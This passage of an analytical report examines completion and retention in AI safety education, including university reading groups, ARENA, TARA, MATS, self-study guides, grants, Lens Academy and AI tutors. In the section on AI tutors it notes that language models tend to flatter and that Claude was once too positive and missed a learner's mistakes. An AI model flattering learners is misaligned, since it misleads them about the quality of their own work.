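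The same pattern appeared at another university, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, though fifteen people in two groups would be weak evidence alone. Poor teaching is not an obvious cause, since all but one of the facilitators at Harvard and MIT had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students.

A commenter on the Harvard and MIT update thought that ten people per group was a lot and might have contributed to the dropout. The governance groups had seven or eight. Members of a large group may feel that nobody will miss them, and trials of peer accountability suggest that obligation to particular people matters. However, organisers may also make groups larger because they expect more people to drop out. Georgia Tech's organisers find that five or six is the best size for a discussion, but recommend starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people and policy groups with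 6 to 8, because they expect to lose half of the technical members and few of the policy members. Where organisers plan like this, large groups will lose more members even if size has no effect.

Selection could explain part of the retention gap. Over the year, Georgia Tech accepted about 36% of policy applicants and 53% of technical ones, but in spring it accepted nearly the same share of both (78% and 77%). It is unclear whether the gap persisted in spring, because the organisers report retention only for the whole year.

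Prior commitment seems at least as likely an explanation. The same commenter guessed that most of the 15 governance participants already cared about the subject. The Harvard and MIT organisers had advertised the technical groups in computer science and mathematics classes and stressed how interesting the problems were, which would attract people curious about AI in general. At Georgia Tech, 28% of people accepted for policy groups were not students, compared with 12% for technical groups. BlueDot's figures also show better attendance among professionals than among undergraduates. The technical material may also be harder.

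Georgia Tech plans to favour in-person groups because engagement seems easier to maintain in them, but its own figures give this little support. The policy groups kept far more of their members than the technical groups, even though about 63% of policy participants were online, compared with 38% of technical participants. Meeting in person could still help within each subject, but it evidently matters less than the other differences between the policy and technical groups.

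The MIT groups lost significantly more people than the Harvard groups. The organisers suggest that this was because the MIT groups started too late in the term, had no office to meet in, and had fewer friends taking part together. They also suspect that MIT students dislike reading groups. Nobody has tested these explanations.

### Reading during the meeting

The Harvard and MIT groups assigned no homework. They extended the course from seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, and participants did all the reading there, with food provided. The organisers found that people understood the texts much better and had better discussions. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* still assigned no work outside its weekly meetings in spring 2026. Georgia Tech is considering returning to this arrangement because so many participants skipped the readings.

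This gives present-biased learners fewer chances to procrastinate. Participants only have to decide whether to go to a meeting that takes place once, rather than whether to read tonight or tomorrow. A free dinner also helps because the benefit is immediate. For the learner with β = 0.5, reading a chapter was worth −1 on the day. Adding a meal worth 2 units makes the evening worth 1, so they go.

At UBC, groups of six to eight read silently for an hour over dinner and then talked for an hour. Lucy and Josh think their retention was strong compared with that of other universities, and suggest that the free meals (10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head) may be why. Their survey got 22 answers after the first session and 16 after the last. If everyone present answered, about 73% stayed. Reading during the meeting ensures that attendees have read the text, but it doesn't ensure that they keep attending.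 Harvard and MIT used the same format and lost more than half of their participants.

The order of topics may matter too. Many Harvard and MIT participants named recent interpretability research as their favourite part, but it came in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had left. The organisers decided to look for ways to move technical material earlier. That could backfire, because the feedback came from people who stayed, and those who left may have found even the earlier weeks too technical. Georgia Tech is now shifting its course towards strategy and the reasons for working on AI safety instead. With a dozen or more groups a year, either programme could try both orders on randomly chosen groups, though detecting anything but a large difference would take several years.

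Harder material seems to need more contact. Georgia Tech ran groups that worked through programming exercises modelled on ARENA's, with mentoring only on request. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the organisers. The organisers have closed the programme and concluded that a demanding curriculum can't run in a "low contact way". UBC had 15 people do similar exercises together for four hours every Thursday, with dinner and a doctoral student to answer questions. Few dropped out over the seven weeks, but the group got only halfway through the first chapter. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Georgia Tech's figure counts people who still work with the organisers, and some of those who left may have finished the exercises.

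### Open admission and retention

Open admission lowers the completion rate more when the organisers could have predicted well which applicants would finish. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 people in summer 2024, and 38 of them completed. Suppose it had had room for only 41 of the 82. Picking them at random would have admitted about 19 of the 38 and left the completion rate at 46%, while picking perfectly would have admitted all 38 and raised the rate to 93%.

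Selection is probably closer to random than organisers would like. The applicants BlueDot's reviewers rated highest were no more engaged than the others. Georgia Tech's organisers call their selection noisy and say they missed several great applicants in the autumn, when they had room for only about 39% of applicants to the technical groups. They advise other universities to run more groups instead. Harvard and MIT enrolled little more than half of their applicants, and only 46% were still attending near the end. AIS Collab Germany turned away just one person in 83, and 46% of its places ended in completion. Attendance and completion are different measures, but these figures give no sign that moderate selectivity does much for retention.

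The case for open admission is that these groups reach people whom selective courses turn away. In early 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course, and its staff acknowledged rejecting people they were later excited about. Some people who took a Hungarian group's online course had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected. In AIS Collab Germany's surveys, about half of the roughly 18 winter respondents and two of the roughly 8 summer respondents said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety.

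Open admission is feasible because volunteers do most of the work. AIS Collab Germany estimates that organising took 9 to 10 hours for each person who finished, or about four and a half hours in winter and six in summer for each person who attended at least once. Much of this time is needed whether groups are full or half empty, so better retention would reduce the hours per finisher. Programmes that offer more need far more organiser time. At Harvard and MIT, over a dozen organisers each worked more than ten hours a week, though that also covered two retreats, an office and a research programme.

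University organisers often care less about completion than about finding a few people who will go further. Yixiong and Parv estimate in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that over 90% of Georgia Tech's organisers and engaged members had come through its introductory groups, while fewer than 20% of the people in those groups became engaged members. They call this "high recall and low precision" because the groups bring in nearly everyone the organisers are looking for, along with many others. If the aim is to find those few people, organisers lose little when someone leaves in week three.

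Surveys taken before and after a reading group can overstate how much it changes the minds of those who stay. At UBC, participants rated their intention to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI at 3.41 out of 5 after the first session and 3.69 after the last, but six fewer people answered the second time. If those six had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence alone would account for the whole rise.

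Early leavers do harm the people who remain in a shrinking group. An organiser could reduce that harm without rejecting anyone by holding the first two sessions as large open meetings, then forming small groups from those who come to the second. None of these programmes has reported trying this. With this approach, AIS Collab Germany would not have planned groups around 55 people who never appeared. Because the groups would form early and stay together, it would also avoid the late reshuffle that BlueDot later regretted.

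## ARENA and the full-time fellowships

Georgia Tech's programming groups modeled their exercises on those of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Around 30 people at a time come to London and work through ARENA's exercises full-time in a shared office, which is about as much contact as a course could arrange. The exercises are also free online, so anyone can attempt the same curriculum at home.

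The eighth run, the latest for which ARENA has published results, lasted five weeks in May and June 2026. It had one week each on the basics of neural networks (optional), transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and language model evaluations. Participants spent the fifth week on a project of their own.

A typical day starts with a lecture, and then participants write code in pairs. In 2023 ARENA gave the hours as nine to five on weekdays. A head teaching assistant and a rotating group of three others help in the room, and anyone who gets stuck can call one over through a messaging app. At the end of the day everyone fills in a two-minute form, and software uses the answers to pair people with partners they work well with.

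ARENA pays no stipend. For its ninth run, in October and November 2026, it offered to cover travel, visas, housing and meals. It expected participants to attend everything after the optional first week.

Twenty-seven people started the eighth run and 26 completed it. Apparently nobody left the seventh run, in January and February 2026. ARENA's figures imply that 29 people started, and 29 answered the survey on the last day. For comparison, BlueDot's best recorded attendance at a last taught session was 74%.

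Completing ARENA means staying until the end. ARENA describes no exam or minimum number of exercises, and several participants in the eighth run reported finishing only about half of the interpretability material. Someone who did the same half at home and then stopped would look like a dropout.

### Self-rated gains in skill

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 on arrival and on the last day. In the eighth run, the average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations. Ratings for particular tasks rose more. For example, confidence in building one standard type of game-playing agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9.

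Participants almost certainly learned a lot, but these figures measure their confidence. A significant minority said afterwards that they had underrated themselves at the start, which makes the gain look larger than it was. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and a similar test on the last day would be better evidence of what they learned.

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same standard alone. The average was 9.6 weeks, the sum of their estimates for the four taught weeks:

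- reinforcement learning: 3.3 weeks
- basics of neural networks: 2.6 weeks
- transformers and interpretability: 2.4 weeks
- evaluations: 1.3 weeks

On these figures, people learn 2.4 times as fast at ARENA as they would at home, assuming they would have kept studying at home. One participant thought the main benefit was that ARENA "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than the speed.

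### The same exercises at home

Nobody seems to have published how many people work through ARENA's exercises on their own, or how many of them finish. ARENA runs a chat group for these learners, but as of its report on the seventh run, it was still only planning to add user accounts and progress trackers to its website. Without those features, ARENA can't easily distinguish someone who finished a chapter from someone who opened it once.

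Local groups have also published few completion figures. A programmer's web page, *ARENA*, mentions a study group formed at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, to cover the material. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* describes a four-week camp planned for 12 people in June 2025, with a syllabus adapted from ARENA's. With 12 people, each dropout lowers the completion rate by about eight percentage points, so organisers would have to pool results from several camps to learn much about completion.

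For its third run, in January 2024, ARENA invited applications for 20 to 40 full-time virtual places and 10 to 15 places in London, a plan close to a direct comparison of virtual and in-person study. Virtual participants would get lectures, feedback on their code and help finding a partner, but ARENA expected them to complete fewer exercises. It doesn't seem to have published any results. It also planned to be more selective for the London places, so a difference in completion could have come from who was admitted.

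### TARA

The best evidence on part-time study of this material comes from the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) in Australia, which teaches part of ARENA's curriculum to people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for weeks at a time. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes the first round, in which participants in Sydney and Melbourne met on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, from 9:30 to 5. They studied for about another three and a half hours during the week.

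Each taught Saturday covered about one day of ARENA. At that pace the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning. They hired one teaching assistant, who worked remotely, and gave everyone a new programming partner each week. The last three weeks were for projects.

Of the 21 people admitted to TARA, 19 (90%) completed it. The organisers had aimed for at least 80% in their Manifund application, *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*. To complete the programme, participants had to attend 10 of the 14 Saturdays and present a project. Each participant also put down a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they completed.

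With so few people, TARA's underlying completion rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, so its 90% is statistically indistinguishable from ARENA's 96%. TARA's result is still encouraging for people with jobs. Most alignment courses that fit around work lose far more of their participants, and TARA kept nearly all of its own without housing them or requiring them to study full-time. It did have a shared room, a teaching assistant, money at stake and an attendance rule that allowed four absences.

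The 19 people who completed TARA estimated, on average, that they had a 41.8% chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone. This isn't directly comparable with TARA's 90% completion rate, because ARENA's full curriculum is about twice as long as what TARA covered, and the two people who left TARA didn't answer. The estimate may also be too high, as students' forecasts were in Bisin and Hyndman's alphabetising experiment.

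TARA has since expanded. By early 2026, it had accepted about 75 people in six cities, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. TARA gives no new completion rate in its advertisement for the next round, but it reports that 60% of 2025 graduates secured a fellowship or AI safety role within a year, meaning 9 of the 15 it tracked. If none of the four untracked graduates did, the figure is 47%.

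### MATS

MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a research fellowship for people who already know the basics. Each fellow works on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute. For summer 2026, MATS offered a 12-week fellowship with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. The ten-week autumn fellowship ended on 4 December and paid $5,000 a month.

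The summer 2026 programme was MATS's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). About 2,200 people applied, according to an unsigned MATS analysis of admissions (2026), so roughly one in 18 got a place.

MATS advertises no completion rate for these programmes. The nearest figure is the share of fellows who go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, which MATS put at about 75% in January 2026 and at over 80% in its autumn announcement. (MATS's *Summer 2022* also gives about 80%, but as a share of the fellows who apply for an extension.) Fellows qualify for the extension through their work in the main programme, so at least three quarters must have reached the end of it. The completion rate is probably well above that, because some fellows finish and then take a job.

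### Why people rarely leave

By the first morning, ARENA participants have taken leave or given up jobs, and many have flown in from another country. If they go home early, they don't get back what they gave up.

The cleared calendar also makes each day's work easier to start. In the earlier example, a chapter took 6 units of effort and brought 10 units of later benefit. Part of that effort, say half, is what the learner gives up to read, such as an evening with their family. With nothing else to do that day, the learner with β = 0.5 gets −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2 from doing the work today, instead of −1.

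Learners would still rather do the work tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5. At ARENA they can't, because tomorrow has its own exercises and a partner who expects them. Someone who takes five weeks off to study at home has the free days but can still put the work off.

Fellows also have a mentor who knows what they promised to do last week. At MATS, mentors and research managers check in regularly and help when a project stalls, much as the university coaches did. A fellow who quits loses the mentor's endorsement, which is required for an extension. ARENA participants have no mentor, but one who misses a day may leave a partner to work alone.

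A summer fellow at MATS receives $1,250 a week, so leaving after four of the 12 weeks would mean giving up $10,000, assuming the payments stopped. But two in five students left ML Safety Scholars, which also paid a stipend, while almost nobody leaves ARENA, which doesn't pay one. The programmes differ too much for this to show that stipends don't help people finish.

MATS fellows have also usually had to write a research plan and then present a poster at a symposium. The plan gives them something to finish early, which leaves less of the hard work for the end. The symposium has a fixed date, and the audience comes from the field they hope to work in. When fellows apply for extensions, reviewers judge both the plan and the poster without knowing whose they are, so a thin poster hurts a fellow's chances.

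These supports can also keep people in a program they would do better to leave. An ARENA participant who realises in week two that they dislike research may stay for the paid room and new friends in London. MATS tries to prevent such mismatches by advising people who want a structured curriculum or clearly defined tasks to reconsider applying.

### Selection before the first day

Neither ARENA nor MATS has reported a trial of any of these features, and ARENA's completion rate can't stand in for one.

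| | Applied | Accepted | Started | Finished | Share of starters | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, January 2026 | about 370 | 38 | 29 | 29 | 100% | 76% |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 35 | 27 | 26 | 96% | 74% |
| TARA, 2025 | 46 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 90% | 90% |

(The 38 include four people from earlier application rounds. ARENA's summary of the May run mentions 30 offers, but only the 35 given later in the same report fits the eight withdrawals and 27 starters.)

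Most of the people ARENA loses withdraw before the programme starts, so its completion rate excludes them. In May, eight of the 35 people it accepted couldn't come because of personal circumstances. Someone whose employer cancels their leave before they fly to London isn't counted, but they would be a dropout if the same thing happened in the third week of an evening course. Measured from acceptance, ARENA keeps about three quarters of its people.

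The application process filters them too. For the eighth run, it took seven weeks and included a form, a coding test and an interview. Successful applicants then waited about six weeks for the course to start. For the ninth run, ARENA also planned to send out about eight hours of preparatory work. People who are short of time or losing interest have many chances to drop out. The coding test is also a small sample of the course, so it is probably a better predictor of who will cope than the written applications that BlueDot's reviewers rated.

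Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, selects fellows through a trial of the work. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates take part in a five-week online programme, and only some continue into the full fellowship. Anyone inclined to give up within a few weeks will probably do so before the fellowship begins. Many MATS applicants have also shown persistence before they are selected. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 summer applicants, about 26%, had applied before.

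Selection could in principle explain ARENA's whole completion rate. Even if only one in ten applicants would have finished the exercises in any setting, the May round had 57 such people, twice as many as there were places. TARA's result is some evidence against this explanation, because TARA accepted 46% of its applicants without an interview or a coding test. But its applicants had selected themselves by being willing to give up 14 Saturdays, and those who joined had also paid a bond.

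ARENA could run a small trial to test how much attending in London helps people finish. Among applicants who pass the interview, it could fill some places by lottery and ask those who miss out to work through the same exercises at home and report their progress each week. Both groups would need the same definition of finishing, such as a set number of exercises. If the true completion rates were 42% at home and 90% in London, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives about 16 people per group. The groups can be this small because participants believe the difference is very large. ARENA could complete the trial within two or three intakes, and could add a third group that has a weekly meeting.

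Career figures have the same weakness. MATS says 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but many of them were presumably heading there when they applied. MATS warns that its 2025 alumni survey, with 123 respondents, is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. At the end of ARENA's eighth run, six of the 26 participants had full-time jobs in the field lined up, but all six had received their offers before the programme began.

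### Cost per participant

ARENA's grants allow a rough estimate of its cost per participant. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895. If it paid for the fourth run, which had 33 in-person participants, the cost was about £7,450 each. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records another grant, of £817,200. If that covered the fifth, sixth and seventh runs, which had 28, 27 and 29 participants, the cost was about £9,700 per participant.

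Both estimates assume that ARENA spent the whole grant on these runs and had no other funding. They leave out the pay that participants gave up to attend.

TARA spent 899 Australian dollars (about £430) per participant, but its venues were free and its organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants. The organisers estimate that their model would be 5 to 15 times cheaper than a residential programme, which is a more realistic comparison than the 20-fold gap in these figures.

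The MATS summer program cost at least $27,000 per fellow, counting the stipend and computing budget but not housing, meals, travel or staff. At current rates, a six-month extension adds about $94,000, although fellows may not use all of the computing budget.

If 42% of ARENA's participants would have finished at home, the programme adds about 54 finishers per 100 people and costs around £18,000 for each additional finisher. The cost of university coaching for each additional student who stayed enrolled is in the same range. ARENA's participants also learn faster and get an introduction to the field. In the eighth run, 12 of the 26 participants asked about their most valuable gain mentioned personal connections.

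### What a part-time learner can copy

ARENA's time estimates are the easiest part to borrow. Its 9.6 weeks of solo study come to about 380 hours, assuming a 40-hour week. At the 11 hours a week that TARA's participants put in, that would take around 35 weeks, and the interpretability chapter alone would take about nine. Someone who plans to finish that chapter is much more likely to succeed than someone who plans to "do ARENA", and can choose another chapter afterwards.

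The estimates also suggest where studying with others matters most. Participants thought the evaluations chapter would take only slightly longer alone than at ARENA, so it suits solo study best, though they also found that its exercises gave less immediate feedback. They expected the reinforcement learning chapter to take more than three times as long alone, so a learner who can find help with only one chapter should choose that one.

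Working with the same partner on a fixed day each week is probably the most useful feature to copy. It is free, and a learner who misses a session lets down a particular person. The choice of partner matters, though. TARA's weekly rotation sometimes paired people of very different skill, and some found this held them back. ARENA used software to match partners, but its participants still disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else. A learner could try two or three partners for a week each, then stay with the one who suits them best.

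Learners can afford more as a group. Most of TARA's costs are fixed, so its organisers calculate that each additional participant costs them about 380 Australian dollars until they need a second teaching assistant. A group of ten could share a few hours of a remote assistant's time each week, agree on a small bond, and book a date to present their projects to a local AI safety group. TARA did all three in some form, so its result supports combining them but doesn't show which part matters.

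People with holiday to spare can also clear their calendar for a week, as BlueDot's one-week courses require. That won't be enough for a whole chapter of ARENA, but it could get someone through the hardest part. It should work better if a study partner takes the same week off.

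## Self-study guides, funded independent study and AI tutors

Someone who can't get into ARENA or find a group nearby can still study alignment on their own with a free guide. These guides take anywhere from a few weekends to several years to work through.

### Four guides

The most recently updated guide covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks. Nanda (2025), in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, divides the route into three stages. In the first, readers code a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), learn four core techniques and do selected parts of ARENA's exercises. Nanda caps this stage at a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, and tells readers to move on even if they don't feel done. The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each,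 and the third is a series of one- or two-week research sprints. Nanda advises readers to drop the project after each sprint unless it is going very well.

This gives readers plenty of places to stop with something finished, even if it is only a three-day experiment and an hour's review of what went wrong. But the cycles get long for people with jobs. At six hours a week, 200 hours takes about 33 weeks, and a five-day project takes nearly seven weeks. Nanda says part-time learners can take longer, but a rule to move on after eight months is much less motivating than one with a one-month limit.

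Gabriel Mukobi's guide covers more ground. In *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (Mukobi, 2022), he sets out seven levels, from the basic arguments about AI risk through programming and machine learning to original experiments. Each has goals that a learner can check, such as training a simple neural network or reproducing the key results of five papers. Mukobi estimates 700 to 1,400 hours in total, based on "at least" 100 to 200 per level. (He added "at least" in response to a reader's comment.)

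He also warns that studying alone will be extremely difficult, and that people may well fail for lack of support rather than lack of skill. He recommends finding a mentor, meeting other learners at least once a week, and making agreements such as owing a friend $20 if a paper is still unread by Monday. Each $20 depends on one small task, so a learner who misses a week still has a reason to read the next paper, although friends can excuse each other from paying.

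In the same reader discussion, a commenter who hires engineers would move the safety material from first to fourth or fifth, because people can learn it on the job more easily than machine learning. Mukobi put it first so that beginners could test whether they care about the subject. If it came fourth, they would spend 300 to 600 hours on programming and machine learning before finding out.

*Study Guide* (Wentworth, 2021) is for people who want to do theoretical research. John Wentworth lists about 25 subjects, including linear algebra, economics and biology, and another 17 that are more generally useful. He doesn't estimate how long they take or set deadlines. If each of the 25 took 100 hours, someone studying six hours a week would need about eight years. Wentworth says that nobody has to study them all, since each subject adds to the ideas a person can draw on. A completion rate would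 therefore mean little. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them, instead of doing set exercises.

*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel) now gives mathematicians and physicists a more self-contained option, with lecture notes and exercises with solutions from the month-long Iliad course. At 40 hours a week, the course would take about 160 hours, so someone studying six hours a week would need about 27 weeks.

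The fourth guide is *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). Its first three chapters cover AI capabilities, risks and strategies for reducing them. Grey and colleagues describe these chapters as a foundation for the six more specialised ones that follow, on subjects such as governance, evaluations and interpretability, so the end of chapter 3 is a natural place to stop. The stated core reading time is 94 minutes for the first chapter, *Capabilities* (Grey and Segerie, 2024), and 122 minutes for the second, *Risks* (Grey and Segerie, 2024). If the other seven are about as long, the core text takes about 16 hours. That is fast for a book of more than 600 pages, and the stated times for technical readings in BlueDot's course were often too short, so it would be safer to allow twice as long.

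| Guide | Hours | At six hours a week | Places to stop | Advice on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | About 200 for the first stage | 33 weeks | After the first stage and after each project | A mentor with weekly check-ins; collaborators |
| Mukobi | At least 700 to 1,400 | 2¼ to 4½ years | After each level | A mentor, weekly meetings, small forfeits |
| Wentworth | None given | Unknown | Anywhere | None on partners or deadlines |
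| Grey and colleagues | About 16 (estimate) | 3 weeks | After each chapter | Join or start a course |

### Whether readers finish

None of these guides gives a completion rate. The Atlas team has the most data on its readers, but most of it comes from taught courses. *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 funding proposal on Manifund, counts more than 400 students, including about 250 a year at ML4Good camps and 100 at French universities. It also mentions many independent readers who had written to thank the team, but gives no number for them.

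The team asks readers to rate each chapter and say how well they understood it. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for older ones. The newer chapters may be better, but ratings of later chapters can also come from a more enthusiastic group, because people who dislike a book tend to stop reading it. The number of ratings per chapter could also show roughly how far readers get. If 200 independent readers rated chapter 1 and 20 rated chapter 9, the team would have a reason to investigate, even though some readers skip chapters and many never fill in a form.

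Readers who want a certificate have to join a course. CeSIA lists attendance at 80% of sessions and a final project among the common requirements. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* is also a cohort course built around a textbook, with eight weeks of readings and discussions followed by four weeks on a project. BlueDot Impact has offered a self-paced version of its governance course. It has about 16 hours of material, divided into weeks only to help people pace themselves. Comparing completion rates for the self-paced and facilitated versions would be informative, though people who choose to study alone may differ from those who apply for a group.

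### Accounts of studying alone

The anecdotes below come from people who chose to write about their studies. None describes giving up on alignment altogether, and people who gave up would have less reason to post about it. The anecdotes can therefore show what goes wrong for learners, but not how often it happens.

In *My AI Safety Independent Research Engineer Path So Far*, a software developer describes planning in early 2022 to become a research engineer at an AI lab within about six months, but it took much longer. The developer emigrated that summer after the war in Ukraine began, read English too slowly to keep up with the literature, and spent too much time on theory for someone better suited to engineering. A weekly meeting might have exposed the excessive focus on theory sooner, but it could not have solved the problems of emigration and slow reading.

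The next year, the developer spent 453 hours on one project over 10 to 12 months, or about ten hours a week. The project led to a workshop paper, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had and stopped after its first presentation. Under Nanda's rule of dropping most projects after a sprint, the team would have decided sooner whether to continue.

The developer now advises people to join a structured programme and start with projects of one or two months. However, the developer also reports achieving more in three weeks of work on a project for the UK AI Security Institute's bounty scheme than in MATS or ARENA. The programmes may have made that later work possible, so the comparison is weak evidence against them.

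Learners also commonly struggle to choose what to study. When one of Nanda's readers asked how long to spend choosing a research area, Nanda answered that trying a small project for a weekend is probably a better test of fit than more reading. The advice appealed to a reader who described following links from one piece of career advice to another, changing plans each time, and learning much less as a result. In *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a spare-time learner describes pairing each reading with an ARENA exercise on the same concepts. This quickly shows whether they have understood the reading, which is useful when nobody else is checking.

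Some people who start with their own plan later join a group as well. *August Recap 2025* (Montoya, 2025) describes how its author designed a roadmap from several popular resources after two years as a data scientist. Within two months he had also joined an AI Safety Collab course and begun an online master's degree. Publishing his progress on a blog may create some obligation to continue, though his readers lose nothing if he stops.

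One commenter on Wentworth's guide called the list too big to cover in a reasonable time and recommended finding a mentor instead. Another came back four years later and found that the list matched what they had studied. The second comment shows that someone can cover much of the list, but not how many people tried.

### Grants for independent study

Grants can give learners time they would otherwise spend at a job. *A Few Thoughts on My Self-Study for Alignment Research* is by a learner who received a grant in June 2022 for six months of self-study from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk. The post, published at the end of December, mostly gives reading advice, such as following one's curiosity because textbooks take a lot of energy, and links to an introduction to type theory that the grantee wrote.

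The post doesn't mention any required output, check-ins or final report, or how much of the planned study the grantee completed. The grant may have had conditions that the writer saw no need to describe. Readers can't tell from the post whether the money led to more study than the grantee would have done anyway.

The developer who planned a six-month move also had support from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Nanda thought Open Philanthropy's early-career funding was probably the best option for people learning interpretability. Neither the developer nor Nanda describes what a grantee has to deliver or who checks it.

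Research grants give people a stronger reason to produce work. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth describes earning about $90,000 a year from grants in 2021. Each application took about a day, and decisions usually came within a month. He published most of his work online, where funders could read it before deciding on his next application. A beginner with one six-month grant has less work to show funders and may not plan to apply again.

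A study grant paid in advance gives learners time but, like a fee they have already paid, no reason to study on a given day. If the grant were paid monthly, after a short call or a page of notes, learners would lose money each month they stopped. If payment depended on impressive results, though, they would have a reason to choose easy topics and hide failures.

A funder can measure completion much more easily than the writer of a guide can, because it knows exactly who started. It could ask every grantee at the beginning what they plan to finish, ask six months later whether they finished it, and publish how many did out of all grantees, including those who didn't reply. To measure the effect of the grant itself, it would also have to award some grants by lottery.

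### Lens Academy

Lens Academy is a free, non-profit platform where students study alone and also take part in a group. It focuses on the risk that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would pursue the wrong goals. Its founder, Luc Brinkman, reports having assembled a founding team by September 2026. The first test group ran for seven weeks earlier that year and had 20 students.

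The platform's *Superintelligence 101* takes about five hours a week for six weeks, according to its June 2026 announcement. Nobody has to apply, and signing up takes two minutes. The main reading is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone.

A participant describes the weekly routine in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. After reading, people write down everything they can remember before looking back at the text. They then note what they found confusing or doubtful, and answer questions that ask them to explain or evaluate an argument. An AI tutor comments on their answers and can explain difficult passages. Each week they also join a group discussion and check in with an assigned partner, who asks whether they have done the reading.

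The participant had previously read papers and posts alone, with no feedback and nothing to encourage regular study. They found the partner "surprisingly effective". This is one favourable account from someone who finished, and the partner's effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the course. In the trial across 247 online courses, asking learners to pick someone to hold them accountable didn't raise completion. Lens assigns the partner and expects weekly contact, which makes the arrangement more likely to raise completion, but only a trial could show whether it does.

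Keeping to one book may also help, because participants don't have to decide what to read next and each discussion builds on the last. The drawback is that one book covers one side of a disputed question in depth. In *Thread*, a forum discussion, participants in an earlier alignment course said they wanted more counterarguments to the case for AI risk. The Lens founder says the book isn't perfect and expects to add other resources, mainly on the wider field and possible next steps.

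Lens tracks attendance automatically but has published no completion rate. A rate from its first group of 20 students would be very imprecise. If 14 had finished, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. When Lens publishes figures, AI Safety Collab will be a fairer comparison than BlueDot because, like Lens, it turns few people away. Lens should also say whether it counts from sign-up or from the first meeting, since a two-minute form probably attracts many people who never attend.

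A low completion rate might be acceptable for Lens Academy, which aims to spend less than $10 per student by using volunteer facilitators and automating administration. At $10 per student and a 20% completion rate, each finisher would cost $50. That figure leaves out the volunteers' time and the cost of building the platform, and it includes people who would have finished without Lens. Some may go on to further study, such as the 21-hour advanced course that Lens announced in *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures*.

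### AI tutors and persistence

An AI tutor could plausibly keep people from quitting when they get stuck. The closest evidence comes from the free programming course, where students who accepted a volunteer's help were more likely to stay, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. A language model can help at any hour, even when no volunteer is available. The Lens participant liked asking questions without leaving the page, whereas a search might lead to a dozen open tabs.

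People who study alone can get much of this from an ordinary chatbot. Nanda suggests explaining each technique to a language model and asking for corrections, or having it write exercises with tests. Because models tend to flatter, he advises pretending that someone else wrote the explanation and asking for harsh criticism. One participant in the *Thread* discussion tried something similar in 2023 with Anthropic's model Claude, which was too positive and missed some mistakes but often helped by restating the participant's explanation in more technical language. Models are far better now, and the ones Nanda recommended in September 2025 are out of date, as he predicted.

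None of this creates an obligation to another person, so a learner who closes the chat window for three weeks doesn't disappoint anyone. A year of text messages didn't improve the results of the college students in Oreopoulos's trial. An AI tutor might do better because it can hold a real conversation, but this still needs to be tested. When the participant who praised Claude listed the benefits of the course, accountability for doing the readings came first.

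Neither Nanda nor Lens presents a trial of whether an AI tutor makes people study for longer. Test scores can't show this, because the average can rise when a tutor drives weaker learners away. Suppose that 50 of 100 learners finish a course without a tutor and average 60 marks on the final test. With a tutor, the ten weakest of those 50, who would have averaged 36, get discouraged and leave. The other 40 then average 66, although nobody has learned more. A trial should therefore report how many people in each group took the test, and follow up those who left.

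Lens could run such a trial fairly easily because it already automates sign-up and tracks progress. It could give the tutor to a random half of its students and keep the readings, questions and meetings the same for everyone. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, it would need about 400 people in each half to reliably detect a rise in completion from 50% to 60%. Comparing students who use the tutor a lot with those who rarely open it would be quicker, but any difference in completion would mostly reflect how keen the students were.

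### A 100-hour guide at six hours a week

This plan is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A learner has six free hours a week and a guide that should take 100 hours. With no interruptions, they finish in 17 weeks. If they lose one week in five to work or illness, they finish in 21 weeks. If the guide also takes 50% longer than its writer expected, they finish in 32 weeks.

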